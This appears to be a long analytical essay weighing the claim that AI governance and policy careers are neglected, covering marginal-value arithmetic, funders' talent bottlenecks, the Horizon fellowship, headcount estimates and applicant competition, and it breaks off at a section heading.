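# The case that AI policy careers are neglected, and the objections to it

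## What it means to call a career neglected, and how the claim began

AI governance is the set of norms, laws, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, and the work of improving them. One example is a law that requires a company to test a model before release. A policy career is a paid job in AI governance, whether in government, a think tank, an advocacy group or the policy team of an AI company. Academics study the same problems at universities. Researchers in the neighbouring field of technical safety try to make AI systems behave as their makers intend, for example by developing methods to find out whether a model is deceiving its testers.

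Since about 2017, a loose network of researchers, funders and training programmes has argued that too few capable people work on AI governance, so one more person can do an unusual amount of good. Most of them worry about catastrophic outcomes from AI, and many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to help others most with their time and money. Critics reply that the field now has enough people, or that policy work achieves less than technical research. Both sides use the word "neglected" in a technical sense.

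The usual definitions come from *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The guide calculates the good an extra person does, which economists would call the marginal value of a worker, by multiplying three factors. Scale is how much better the world would be if the whole problem were solved. Solvability, which most writers call tractability, is the share of the problem that doubling the effort would solve. Neglectedness is how few people or dollars are already devoted to the problem.

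### The arithmetic behind the claim

A short formula captures most neglectedness arguments. Let N be the number of people in a field, and suppose that the field's total benefit is

B(N) = k ln N,

where ln is the natural logarithm and k is a constant that rises with the importance and the tractability of the problem. One more worker raises the total by k ln(N + 1) − k ln N. That difference equals k ln(1 + 1/N), which comes very close to k/N once the field has more than a handful of people. With ten workers already in place, the exact gain is 0.095k and the approximation gives 0.1k.

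Each doubling of the field adds the same amount, about 0.69k, whether the field grows from 10 people to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. If two fields have the same k, but one has 100 workers and the other 1,000, a newcomer does ten times as much good in the smaller one. That advantage disappears if the smaller field's k is a tenth as large. Headcount alone is therefore not enough to decide where someone should work, because a critic can accept every number and still argue that policy work has a low k.

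Marginal value also differs from average value. In a field of 100 people, the average worker accounts for about 0.046k, while the next recruit adds about 0.01k. So a field's good record is weak evidence about what one more person would achieve there.

The curve need not be a logarithm. *Concave and convex altruism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, derives the same result but cautions that "it's neat in large part because we decided to make it neat". In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt gave a reason to expect something close to a logarithm. The argument treats a field as a stock of many separate problems, such as a range of related policy changes to lobby for. It assumes that their difficulties are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, that hard problems are on average worth no more than easy ones, and that people solve the easy ones first. Each tenfold step up in difficulty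 then contains about as much benefit as the step before it but takes ten times the work, so total benefit grows roughly with the logarithm of effort. The argument fails where one discovery is worth far more than all the others, and Cotton-Barratt warned that the approximation can break down near the beginning or the end of a field.

The formula fails for very small fields, and AI governance was tiny when people first called it neglected. Taken literally, the formula gives a field with one worker a total benefit of zero and a field with none a benefit of minus infinity. New fields also take effort to establish. A lone newcomer with no colleagues, employer or agreed list of questions may add almost nothing, while the tenth may make the first nine productive. Returns increase in that range. They also increase when a campaign must win a majority for a bill, because effort that falls short of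 the threshold achieves nothing.

Extreme neglect can be a symptom of low tractability, as readers of *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argued in the comments. One called the logarithmic model "essentially an ignorance prior", a default for people who know nothing about a problem's structure. When COVID appeared, the commenter wrote, raising vaccine spending from $1 million to $2 million would have given no appreciable chance of success, whereas raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have. Another had looked for organisations to fund on adaptation to extreme heat, found none, and concluded that there was nowhere to give the money.

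The formula also treats workers as interchangeable. But 80,000 Hours itself estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median, so who joins may matter more than how many already have. A small N is also encouraging only if other people stay away for bad reasons. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that neglectedness becomes a weak proxy for marginal impact when other people share one's values and know the facts, because they would already have taken the best opportunities. Anyone who calls AI governance neglected therefore needs to explain why everyone else has overlooked it.

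### Dafoe's shortage of scholars

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, observed in *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018) that leaders of governments and firms were asking for guidance while "scholarly attention to the AI revolution remains negligible". The research agenda, first drafted in July 2017, covers extreme risks: surveillance that makes dictatorship permanent, war between great powers, superhuman systems that do not share human values, and competition so fierce that it erodes what people value. Dafoe called these possibilities "strikingly neglected, in part because they involve massive global and intergenerational externalities".

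An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. A company or state that races ahead in AI collects much of the gain, while the danger spreads to other countries and later generations, who have no say in the decision. Nobody in particular profits from studying how to contain that danger. In the model's terms this is a bad reason for neglect, so a low headcount would be a sign of opportunity. The explanation is plausible, but Dafoe asserted it in a sentence and did not measure how much attention the subject received.

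The agenda also makes a large claim about k. Dafoe wrote that building the right institutions is "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for handling the risks adequately, and that without them it might take "a technical miracle" to come through safely. This claim is about the importance of the goal, and readers should be cautious about using it to rank careers. Good institutions would presumably fund technical safety research and act on it, so that research may still be needed even if such institutions are sufficient. An institution can also be important without one extra person being able to change it much.

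In the agenda, "neglected" refers to research. Dafoe told readers to look for questions that are important, tractable and neglected, and described the neglected ones as those that add nothing directly to anyone's profit or power and that lie outside the traditional disciplines. Extending the claim to government jobs requires a further argument. A shortage of professors studying AI does not establish that ministries lack staff, or that one more official would change what a ministry does. The shortage might even be a reason not to enter government early, if officials would have no worked-out ideas to carry out.

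In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, published in May 2018 as *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Dafoe moved partway towards the claim that these careers are neglected. He described a group of almost a dozen people and a field about two years behind technical safety. He agreed with Wiblin that demand for people who understood the subject would probably outrun supply. The demand extended beyond universities to industry, government and philanthropy, he said, which made moving into AI governance safer than it looked for someone leaving a traditional discipline.

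The practical advice in the interview is nonetheless mostly about research: reading, finding a manageable project, looking for a sympathetic supervisor, and applying for an internship at the institute. He also declined to use neglectedness as a guide for individuals. He thought too little was known about which problems were central, so people should ask what they were good at and what drove them instead of hunting for "the highest-leverage, most-neglected problem". On this view, the field as a whole can be neglected even if no one can say which work within it is most neglected.

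Two years later, in *AI Governance*, an essay on how such work has an effect, Dafoe (2020) still described the field as "relatively neglected" and went further towards policy. He reasoned that at some point someone such as a chief executive, general, diplomat or head of state makes a decision that matters, and that research helps by building up assets that improve the decision. On what Dafoe called the product model, the asset is a written answer to a question, as with research that yields a vaccine. On the field-building model, which he preferred, the assets are mainly people and their competence, contacts and standing. He guessed that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research lies outside the written product. For technical safety research, he put more weight on the product, but still under half.

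Dafoe's example was the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped others foresee the need for global control, but no plan from that time could have anticipated the bargaining between Truman and Stalin or the technical details of handling uranium. Dafoe argued that it would have helped to have a range of experts ready to adapt what they knew, with "trusted access to those who have power 'in the room'".

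So he extends his argument to policy influence but doesn't say that governments need more staff. The people he had in mind advise the powerful because of their expertise, which they still acquire through research. The 80% is a personal estimate with no calculation behind it. It is also hard to reconcile with the k/N formula. If early researchers do most of their good by training and placing later ones, each arrival makes the next more productive, so returns rise at first. The whole value then depends on what the later arrivals eventually accomplish, which nobody could observe in 2020.

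### Flynn's advice to wait

Carrick Flynn, a colleague of Dafoe's, had already written for people choosing jobs, and had told most of them that there was little they could do yet. Flynn had been the institute's main recruiter for over a year and managed its AI strategy programme. *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (Flynn, 2017) argued that a shortage of one skill was holding back the rest of the field. Flynn called this skill "disentanglement research", which means taking a question so tangled that nobody knows how to begin on it and breaking it into parts that ordinary researchers can study. Examples of such questions are how an AI arms race starts, how one could be slowed, and whether the world is safer with one leading developer or several. Flynn's example of someone who did this well was Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the institute and wrote *Superintelligence*.

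By this account, the skill was rare and not closely correlated with other talents. Flynn had tried it and failed, and knew of no good way to identify people who had it except by a record of having done it before. Almost all other work depended on it. Nobody knew whether the risk would fall if governments funded more AI research, set up a national laboratory, or made developers strictly liable for accidents. A wrong choice could be hard to undo, since legislatures rarely pass a law and then its exact opposite. Flynn thought only three recommendations to governments were robust: fund safety research, commit to a principle of the common good, and avoid arms races. Flynn tentatively added a fourth, joint research projects between governments on neutral ground. Thoughtful people had even offered arguments that openness and government regulation might do harm, and that invasive surveillance might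 do good.

Institutions were also short of capacity. The Future of Humanity Institute had four operations posts to fill within months, and it could not take on researchers quickly without managers and administrators. One reviewer of the draft said that the field desperately needed new institutions, but that people in it could not know which ones to build until they had answered more of the basic questions.

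Based on this diagnosis, the advice was that anyone with a record in disentanglement should get in touch at once, as should people with expertise in certain areas, including Chinese politics, international relations, forecasting and law. Experienced managers were also welcome. The large majority, "even extremely talented people", would struggle to contribute directly for now. They should study, build up their credentials and seek positions of influence, above all in the US federal government, so that they could act together when a direction emerged. The time to act might then be short, and a trained reserve would be very valuable.

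Flynn's argument comes close to rebutting the k/N formula. The field was tiny, yet most newcomers would add almost nothing in the short run, because workers differed greatly in how much they could contribute and early progress depended on a few of them. Flynn still rated the expected value of joining as extremely high, because newcomers would be in a position to do useful work later, though only if the strategic questions became clear enough in time.

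Several readers doubted that it would. One, who claimed an inside view of policymaking, predicted that AI "will not remain neglected for long" and that silence from careful people would leave the field to careless ones. People who speak early gain influence that latecomers cannot easily win back. Another reader, with experience of medical institutions, doubted that clever outsiders could understand complex organisations by reasoning alone, and suggested working inside them, on lesser issues if necessary, to learn how they function. This leads to much the same career as Flynn's advice but for the opposite reason, since the reader expected experience in government to produce the clarity that Flynn expected from theorists. The post is now labelled "(No longer endorsed)", so it is evidence of how the field looked to a well-placed recruiter in 2017, not of what Flynn thinks today. Luke Muehlhauser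 of the funder Open Philanthropy later developed the idea of a bottleneck more fully.

### From research to jobs

The plainest early comparison with technical work is in *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, a career review by Miles Brundage, a researcher at the institute. 80,000 Hours published it in 2017 and now marks it as likely to be outdated. Brundage noted the rapid growth of technical safety research and called policy and strategy "just as important" and "relatively more neglected". In the model's terms, policy and strategy have an equal k and a smaller N. Brundage said in 80,000 Hours' *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* that he had moved from energy policy because AI seemed to him "more of a neglected area".

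The size of N depended on which work was counted. Brundage estimated that less than 10% of work on AI policy dealt with highly capable future systems, and that the rest concerned topics such as driverless cars and drones. Counting only the work on future systems makes the field look at least ten times as neglected. 80,000 Hours itself cautions that narrowly defined problems tend to score better than broad ones, and that scale and headcount must refer to the same problem. Brundage conceded that the line between the two kinds of work was "not very solid", and recommended near-term policy jobs as experience for long-term ones.

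Unlike Dafoe's agenda, the guide goes beyond research. For the moment Brundage still favoured analysis over advocacy, because there were few good proposals to promote. But somebody would have to put policies into practice, and he urged readers to aim for senior posts in government and the leading AI companies, because he thought these posts were "hugely influential" and should go to people who understand the issues. The k/N formula does not cover that argument. A job on the staff of the US National Security Council will normally be filled whether or not a reader of the guide applies, so taking it leaves N unchanged. The applicant's contribution is their counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with them in the job and what would have happened with the runner-up.

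## The case that skilled governance people are scarce

Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, began making grants for AI governance in about 2015 and had trouble spending as much as it wanted. Luke Muehlhauser, who led that work, explained why in 2021, writing in a personal capacity for readers who shared his concern for the long-run future. He named the three shortages that most limited what the field could do, and a shortage of money was not one of them.

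### Muehlhauser's three bottlenecks

The first was a shortage of longtermists, people who regard improving the long-run future as a key moral priority. Muehlhauser started from an estimate of about 6,500 active effective altruists and a 2019 survey in which 40% of respondents ranked the long-term future as their top cause. That gives 2,600 people, which he rounded to "a few thousand" worldwide. By comparison, the United States alone had about 700,000 registered Libertarian voters and 3.3 million vegetarians. Only some longtermists had the interests, skills and experience that AI governance requires.

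Most of Muehlhauser's grants supported people who, as far as he knew, were not longtermists. A funder can pay such people if it knows which goals they should pursue, but Muehlhauser seldom did, and this was the second bottleneck. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field and found very little agreement, even on whether faster or slower AI progress would lower the risk. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, an earlier statement of the funder's priorities, he gave the example of tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, which might reduce catastrophic risk or might increase it by shifting development to states with lower safety standards.

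He called this "sign uncertainty", and it deters funders because it lowers a grant's expected value. Muehlhauser imagined a $1 million grant with a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, at $25,000 per unit. If the grant also has a 20% chance of destroying 100 units, leaving a 40% chance of no effect, the expected value falls to 40 − 20 = 20 units and the cost per unit doubles to $50,000. In the k/N formula, sign uncertainty is doubt about whether k is above zero. If k is negative, a small field is a reason to stay away, because a newcomer does more harm there than in a large one.

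The third bottleneck was that Muehlhauser found it hard to write a brief asking outside researchers to work out which goals are good, because how people approach that question depends on which outcomes they care about. He could not hire enough longtermists, did not know what to ask other people to do, and could not easily hire other people to find out.

One reader disputed the second point. Muehlhauser had warned that several people, himself included, had tried to clarify the goals without much success. The reader had looked for lists of candidate goals, scenario plans and tabletop exercises, found very few, and concluded that almost nobody had tried. The disagreement matters for anyone choosing a career, because if Muehlhauser was right, the work was hard and one more analyst would probably add little, but if the reader was right, the work was neglected.

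All three bottlenecks also depend on one funder's standard. Muehlhauser recommended a grant only if he expected it to do enough good per dollar from a longtermist perspective, and a foundation with other aims might have found plenty of people to support.

Muehlhauser tentatively concluded that, while the goals remained unclear, people should choose jobs partly for what they would learn. They could also spend years earning credibility in government or industry, so that they would be well placed once it was clearer what to do. Flynn had given most readers similar advice in 2017. Muehlhauser added that working in government or industry would itself help clarify the goals, because people there learn what officials and executives can and cannot do.

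The preparation was for a possible "AI crunch time", when people would make the decisions that matter most for how advanced AI turns out. If one came before 2100, Muehlhauser thought it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. He expected the main decision-makers to be technology and national security officials in the United States, China and a few other places, the AI companies with the most computing power, and perhaps some semiconductor firms. He did not argue for these guesses, and the range of dates is wide enough to change the advice. Someone who started work at 25 in 2021 would be 29 in 2025 and 64 in 2060. If the crunch began early, most of the people who had followed the plan would still be in junior posts.

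### Which skills were missing

By the end of 2023, Open Philanthropy had described the people it wanted in more detail. *AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See* (Hazell, 2023) listed twelve profiles, based partly on conversations with many experts about gaps in the field. Three were technical: an engineer from a chip or cloud company, a machine learning researcher willing to move into testing and threat assessment, and a security specialist who could protect advanced models from theft. Seven came from other professions: a lawyer who knew liability or antitrust, a national security expert with experience of treaties, a biologist who had worked on biosecurity policy, a growth economist, a specialist in technical standards, a writer suited to journalism, and an academic able to found a university institute. The last two were an experienced manager who wanted to move into policy and a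 Washington professional with a record of changing policy, preferably with support from both parties.

Most of these people would be well into another career. A field can therefore have many graduates applying for jobs and still have no chip engineers, which is one reason total headcount is a poor test of the scarcity claim. Hazell was also advertising a grant programme, and did not rank the gaps or count vacancies.

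After the November 2024 US elections, with Republicans about to control the White House and both houses of Congress, Muehlhauser said his team had spent years looking for right-of-centre policy groups to support. Millions of dollars were available, perhaps tens of millions, but he had found only a few groups likely to do enough to reduce catastrophic risk.

In the exchange that followed, Muehlhauser acknowledged that Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife and a major source of Open Philanthropy's money, did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy, but he said other donors had consistently been willing to pay for such work. A critic answered that the foundation's reluctance discouraged people from starting these groups, and that Muehlhauser's team had never met most of those who could run them. Few people will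 leave a job to found an organisation they expect nobody to fund, so the foundation's reluctance may have caused some of the shortage.

### From scarce longtermists to scarce expertise

Ben Garfinkel, the executive director of GovAI, writes in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that decision-makers often lack essential information about what AI systems can already do, and do not have a full picture of their policy options. He adds that expertise and staffing in key institutions, especially government bodies, are "normally uncomfortably scarce". An official does not have to be a longtermist to fill that gap.

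People outside the network agree with this version. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation by a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, quotes Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, as saying that the lack of expertise left government "constantly playing catch-up". The Republican senator Ted Cruz said that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI. Unlike GovAI, neither man trains policy staff for a living, so their complaints usefully support Garfinkel's. Founders Pledge adds that fewer than 1% of AI PhD graduates go into government. That share is low, but it does not establish how many such people government needs, or whether a PhD in AI makes someone good at policy.

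Proponents of the broader claim also explain why the gap persists, as any neglectedness argument must. Government pays scientists and engineers much less than companies do, and its hiring is slow and hard to navigate. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, described another obstacle in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). When he was recruiting for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, in 2019, many applicants knew the technology well but had never worked in policy, which made hiring them risky. It was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. On this account, willing experts and interested offices both exist but lack a way to find and trust each other.

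GovAI tries to increase the supply of skilled people through a three-month, full-time fellowship in which participants carry out a supervised research project, attend seminars and meet people in the field. Garfinkel gives a record 74 participants for 2025. The report's section on talent gives 81, up 125% from the year before, which implies about 36 in 2024. GovAI ran three groups instead of two, including its first in Washington, and applications nearly doubled to 18,000. About 60% of alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish. Most of the others are in graduate study, temporary posts or other fields, including other parts of AI safety.

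GovAI has also changed its view of which people are scarce. In 2018 Dafoe, then its director, wrote about a shortage of scholars. For 2026 GovAI reported an "urgent demand for non-research focused talent" and planned a trial track for people with experience in communications, operations, fundraising, advocacy and programme management. It also planned a part-time course for congressional and executive staff. Teaching people who already work in government would ease a shortage of expertise without anyone changing career.

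### How a Horizon fellowship works

The best-documented attempt to put experts into government offices began as the Technology Policy Fellowship, which Open Philanthropy announced in 2021. The funder wanted more people working on the areas of US policy that overlapped with its longtermist work, especially AI and biosecurity. Zwetsloot ran the project, and Open Philanthropy supported 15 fellows in the first class, who started work in the summer of 2022. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* (2022) puts the cost of that class at $2,869,940, or about $191,000 per fellow, including grants to some of the host offices. After one cycle Zwetsloot's team turned the project into the independent Horizon Institute, and Open Philanthropy closed its own programme.

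Applicants answer written questions, attend interviews and complete short paid work tests, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. Those who succeed train part-time and mostly online from January to March, so they can keep their jobs. They study how the federal government operates, how to write a policy memo, and the main debates on AI and biosecurity. Training ends with a weekend in Washington, where they meet dozens of people who work on technology policy.

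Matching takes place in April and May. Fellows apply within one of three tracks: executive agencies, Congress or think tanks. According to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), fellows in the 2027 programme choose which hosts to approach, and Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and helps them prepare for interviews. Opportunity Desk reports that most fellows get more than one offer.

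They then work full-time at the host for one or two years, and some split that time between two places. Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O'Neil ('25) Enters the Policy World* describes a biosecurity graduate who was to start at a think tank, the Council on Strategic Risks, and then move to the executive branch. The host and the fellow decide what the fellow works on, but the Horizon Institute for Public Service provides the money. It advertises salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000, depending on experience. In 2023 most fellows had a base salary of $105,000, and Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he did not want to pay so much that he attracted people who would later refuse a government salary. Towards the end of the fellowship, Horizon helps fellows look for permanent jobs.

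### What the placement figures can show

More than 80 fellows took up full-time placements between 2022 and early 2026, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. That count appears to include Open Philanthropy's first class. Horizon called its 2025 class of 27 "our largest cohort yet", according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026). Hosts have included the Departments of State, Defense and Commerce, both houses of Congress, and think tanks such as Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment.

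Founders Pledge found that all of Horizon's fellows, then just over 50, had secured placements, and that everyone who had finished had stayed in policy or public service. Horizon's more recent figure for alumni is also 100%, but it includes those who went on to graduate programmes. GovAI's 60% covers only longer-term jobs in AI governance, so the two rates do not show which programme does better.

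Neither rate measures counterfactual impact. Horizon selects people who want policy careers and are good enough to get them, and some would have found a way in without help. O'Neil, for example, had already gone back to university to move towards policy. If 60 of 80 fellows would have entered policy anyway, the programme has added 20 careers, even though all 80 alumni count as successes. A better test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection. Founders Pledge instead relied on interviews with fellows, who felt that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service. Its evaluators thought it too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

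Someone who takes an ordinary government vacancy mostly displaces a runner-up, but a fellow whom Horizon pays can be an additional staff member in an office with no budget for another post. That is an advantage over applying for an existing job, although the office might otherwise have got a fellow from TechCongress or the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which run similar schemes. But an office's willingness to accept free help is weak evidence that it badly needs that help. A permanent job offer is better evidence, because the office then has to spend its own money.

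Zwetsloot's clearest example of a fellowship adding value had little to do with AI. One fellow helped run the federal programme that sent out free COVID tests and masks, in a new office that might otherwise have struggled to find staff. Zwetsloot expected most of the benefits of fellowships to be longer-term and more "nebulous". He also said fellowships were too small to meet the need, which required permanent expertise inside government.

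The government's own recruitment is much larger. LawAI's *US Tech Force* reports that the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired about 250 people, and that the next administration planned a Tech Force of about 1,000 fellows a year. But Tech Force recruits software engineers, data analysts and technical project managers, so it may do little for a congressional office that needs someone to analyse an AI bill.

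### The charge that a funder was staffing Congress

Horizon's outside funding drew political criticism. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* traces Horizon's links to effective altruism through its donors and its leaders' earlier jobs. Horizon did depend on one donor in its early years. Grantable's list of grants, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, shows $11,837,990 from Good Ventures in 2023, about 99% of the total recorded for that year. The largest 2022 entry is $6,451,344 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money for other donors.

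The newspaper's main example is export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support. One fellow worked in favour of such controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Another studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that administers them. Both fellows received offers to stay in government. The Republican senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying top chips. Banks's office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

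This shows that fellows worked on subjects their funder cared about, but not that they changed anyone's position. National security hawks wanted export controls for their own reasons. A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows held a wide range of views, and some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation. Of the congressional placements it counted, nine were with Republicans and six with Democrats.

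The charge of a conflict of interest does not depend on proof of influence. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" to help write the rules for its own field. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and some fellows came from AI companies. But the newspaper's own complaint was about support for restrictions on chip sales, which parts of the industry oppose, so the interests involved were less uniform than Stretton's objection suggests. Still, a private donor with views on AI policy was paying people who worked for legislators.

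Horizon replied that the fellowship is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", that it does not screen applicants for ideology, and that hosts direct the fellows' work. Zwetsloot had earlier told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon turns down donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes. But the programme was less neutral at first, since in 2021 Open Philanthropy especially wanted applicants who shared its focus on the long-run effects of AI and a few other technologies. Horizon may well have dropped that preference when it became independent, though people who share the focus may still be more likely to hear of the fellowship and apply.

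The reply also changes what the fellowship adds to the case for scarcity. If fellows hold varied views and do what their hosts ask, a funder worried about catastrophe has to believe that better-informed offices will make safer decisions, even though an office could use the same expertise to argue against safety rules. If most fellows share the funder's aims, they do more to ease Muehlhauser's first bottleneck, but Stretton's objection becomes harder to answer.

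## Is the field now crowded?

In 2018 Dafoe described a group of almost a dozen people. By 2025 GovAI had about 40. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists it among 49 non-technical organisations. This growth weakens any claim that rests on few people working in the field, though how much depends on whom one counts.

### Two headcounts and the ratio between them

In 2022 McAleese estimated that about 300 people worked in technical safety research and 100 in non-technical work, which covers policy, governance research and advocacy. For 2025 he estimated about 600 in technical research and 500 in non-technical work. These figures are full-time equivalents, so two half-time staff count as one person. He listed organisations, looked at each one's staff page, LinkedIn entries and published work, and then made "an intuitive guess" at how many people there worked on safety.

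By the k/N formula, if both fields have the same k, one more governance worker in 2022 did as much good as (k/100) ÷ (k/300) = 3 more technical workers. By 2025 the ratio had fallen to (k/500) ÷ (k/600) = 1.2. On these numbers, governance lost most of its advantage in three years, and a newcomer to it did a fifth as much good as in 2022.

Part of that fall probably comes from better searching. McAleese told a reader that his later list had more organisations on it, which raised his estimates for earlier years too. Based on the founding dates in his table, organisations that already existed in 2022 account for 386 of the technical workers and 294 of the non-technical ones. If they had all reached their present size by then, the ratio in 2022 would have been 1.3, hardly different from 2025. Many were surely smaller, and the true ratio was higher if governance groups have grown faster since,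 but the evidence for a ratio of 3 is weak.

Readers also objected to the technical total. McAleese estimated that Anthropic had 40 safety researchers and Google DeepMind had 30, but one reader thought DeepMind's team had passed 40. He replied that he had looked for teams working on safety full-time, and that including people who work on it only occasionally might raise the total a good deal. Another reader noticed that he had revised his figures for past years upwards, and inferred that the true number of technical researchers was probably 50% to 100% higher than his current count.

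The governance total also has gaps. The table includes 85 people at three Western government bodies: the European AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It omits congressional offices and ministries, so a Horizon fellow who takes a permanent job with a Senate committee is no longer counted. It also omits Anthropic's policy staff. But it includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which study many social effects of AI besides catastrophe.

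The last two rows below use invented governance totals to show how far these choices can move the answer.

| Who counts | Technical | Governance | Technical workers that one more governance worker is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, original estimate | 300 | 100 | 3.0 |
| 2022, recalculated from the 2025 table | 386 | 294 | 1.3 |
| 2025, original estimate | 600 | 500 | 1.2 |
| 2025, technical count raised by 50% | 900 | 500 | 1.8 |
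| 2025, technical count doubled | 1,200 | 500 | 2.4 |
| 2025, 500 more officials and company staff | 600 | 1,000 | 0.6 |
| 2025, only half of governance staff relevant | 600 | 250 | 2.4 |

In 2026 people were still extrapolating from McAleese's work. In May a reader of Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) extended the growth curve to about 1,400 people in both fields together. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving thought this was too low because the 2025 figures had left out company staff and academics. Neither made a new count, and a combined total doesn't show whether the ratio between the fields has changed. In March the columnist Parmy Olson wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. That would be a few hundred people, which is closer to a narrow count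 of specialists than to McAleese's total.

A field can also be small for the task it faces, regardless of how it compares with other fields. One of McAleese's readers suggested a comparison with jobs in climate change, and another objected that most "green jobs" are not research. Another comparison, based on estimates from ChatGPT, was with the Human Genome Project and its roughly 3,000 researchers.

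The number of people working on the other side may be a better measure of how crowded policy work is. Michael Dickens, who surveyed the field for the research group Rethink Priorities, says AI companies spend their policy money mostly on arguing against safety rules, but he doesn't estimate how many lobbyists they have. Even if that number were known, a badly outnumbered side would not necessarily gain the most from a recruit. Suppose a bill's chance of passing equals its supporters' share of everyone working on it. If there are 100 supporters, one more adds about 0.25 percentage points against 100 opponents, 0.09 against 900, and 0.14 against 20. In this simple model, an extra supporter matters most when the sides are evenly matched.

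### Applicants and places

The field is clearly crowded at entry level. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025, about 220 for each place even on its higher count of participants, though some people may have applied to more than one round. Horizon took only 27 fellows that year. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank with offices in Washington and London, expects to take up to 45 people for three months, according to its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*. It pays them $18,000 or $24,000 depending on seniority, and accepts people with no policy experience. The final number will depend partly on the quality of the applicants, so IAPS could leave places empty while rejecting most people who apply.

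Some rejected applicants would have done well. *How to Properly Reject AI Safety Fellowship Applicants* (2026), which draws on rejection letters from more than 20 organisations, sorts them into near misses, people who need more training, people who applied to the wrong programme, and long shots. Horizon seems to consider its best rejected applicants suitable, since its career accelerator invites them to a workshop in Washington at its own expense, gives them $400 of credit for help with applications and puts them on lists of promising candidates.

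Still, the number of applicants per place measures how hard it is to get in, not how much difference the successful candidate makes. Two offices might each have 200 applicants for one vacancy. If the best candidate at the first office would do 100 units of good a year and the runner-up 40, hiring the best one adds 60. If the best at the second would do 100 and the runner-up 99, hiring the best one adds 1.

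An applicant's odds matter as well as the gap. Someone who doesn't know where they rank has a 1 in 200 chance of being the best applicant, so applying to the first office is worth 60 ÷ 200 = 0.3 units on average, and applying to the second is worth 0.005. If each application takes ten hours, the 200 applicants to either office together spend 2,000 hours, about one person's working year, to fill a single post.

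In *Advice to pivot into AI Safety is likely miscalibrated*, Dan MacKinlay (2025) calculates how a successful applicant's expected advantage over the person displaced changes as more people apply, which depends on how unevenly talent is spread. If ability follows an exponential distribution, in which the best people are better than average but not transformatively so, the expected advantage equals the average impact of everyone in the pool, however many apply. If a few people would have far more impact than everyone else, the advantage grows as more people apply, because whoever comes first among thousands is more likely to be one of those few. In a Fréchet distribution with a shape parameter of 2, a standard model of such extremes, a hundred times as many applicants makes the expected advantage ten times larger.

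80,000 Hours estimates that top performers often achieve 10 to 100 times as much as the median. If correct, this favours the second picture. MacKinlay argues that nobody has measured the spread in performance for AI safety jobs, and that applicants also lack good data on success rates.

His example is Alice, a software engineer in her mid-thirties who gives part of her salary to charity and is thinking of living on savings for six months while she looks for work in AI safety, perhaps in governance. If talent is distributed exponentially, her expected impact never makes up for the lost pay and donations. If talent is distributed very unevenly, it might, but then too many people try. In one version of the model, the total benefit peaks at about 11,600 applicants, but people acting in their own interest keep applying until there are more than 178,000. The field gains from another applicant only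 if that person adds at least $18,000 of expected impact a year, but one more attempt costs Alice about $690.

Those figures are illustrative and apply to someone with a lot to lose. MacKinlay thinks the problem is milder for people early in their careers, and that someone founding an organisation needs a different model. In his model, a failed attempt is also a pure loss, although some people would learn something useful from it. He advises people to apply for a few jobs before resigning from their present one, and to treat a funder's refusal to pay for a career change as a warning.

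### The dispute over grantmakers

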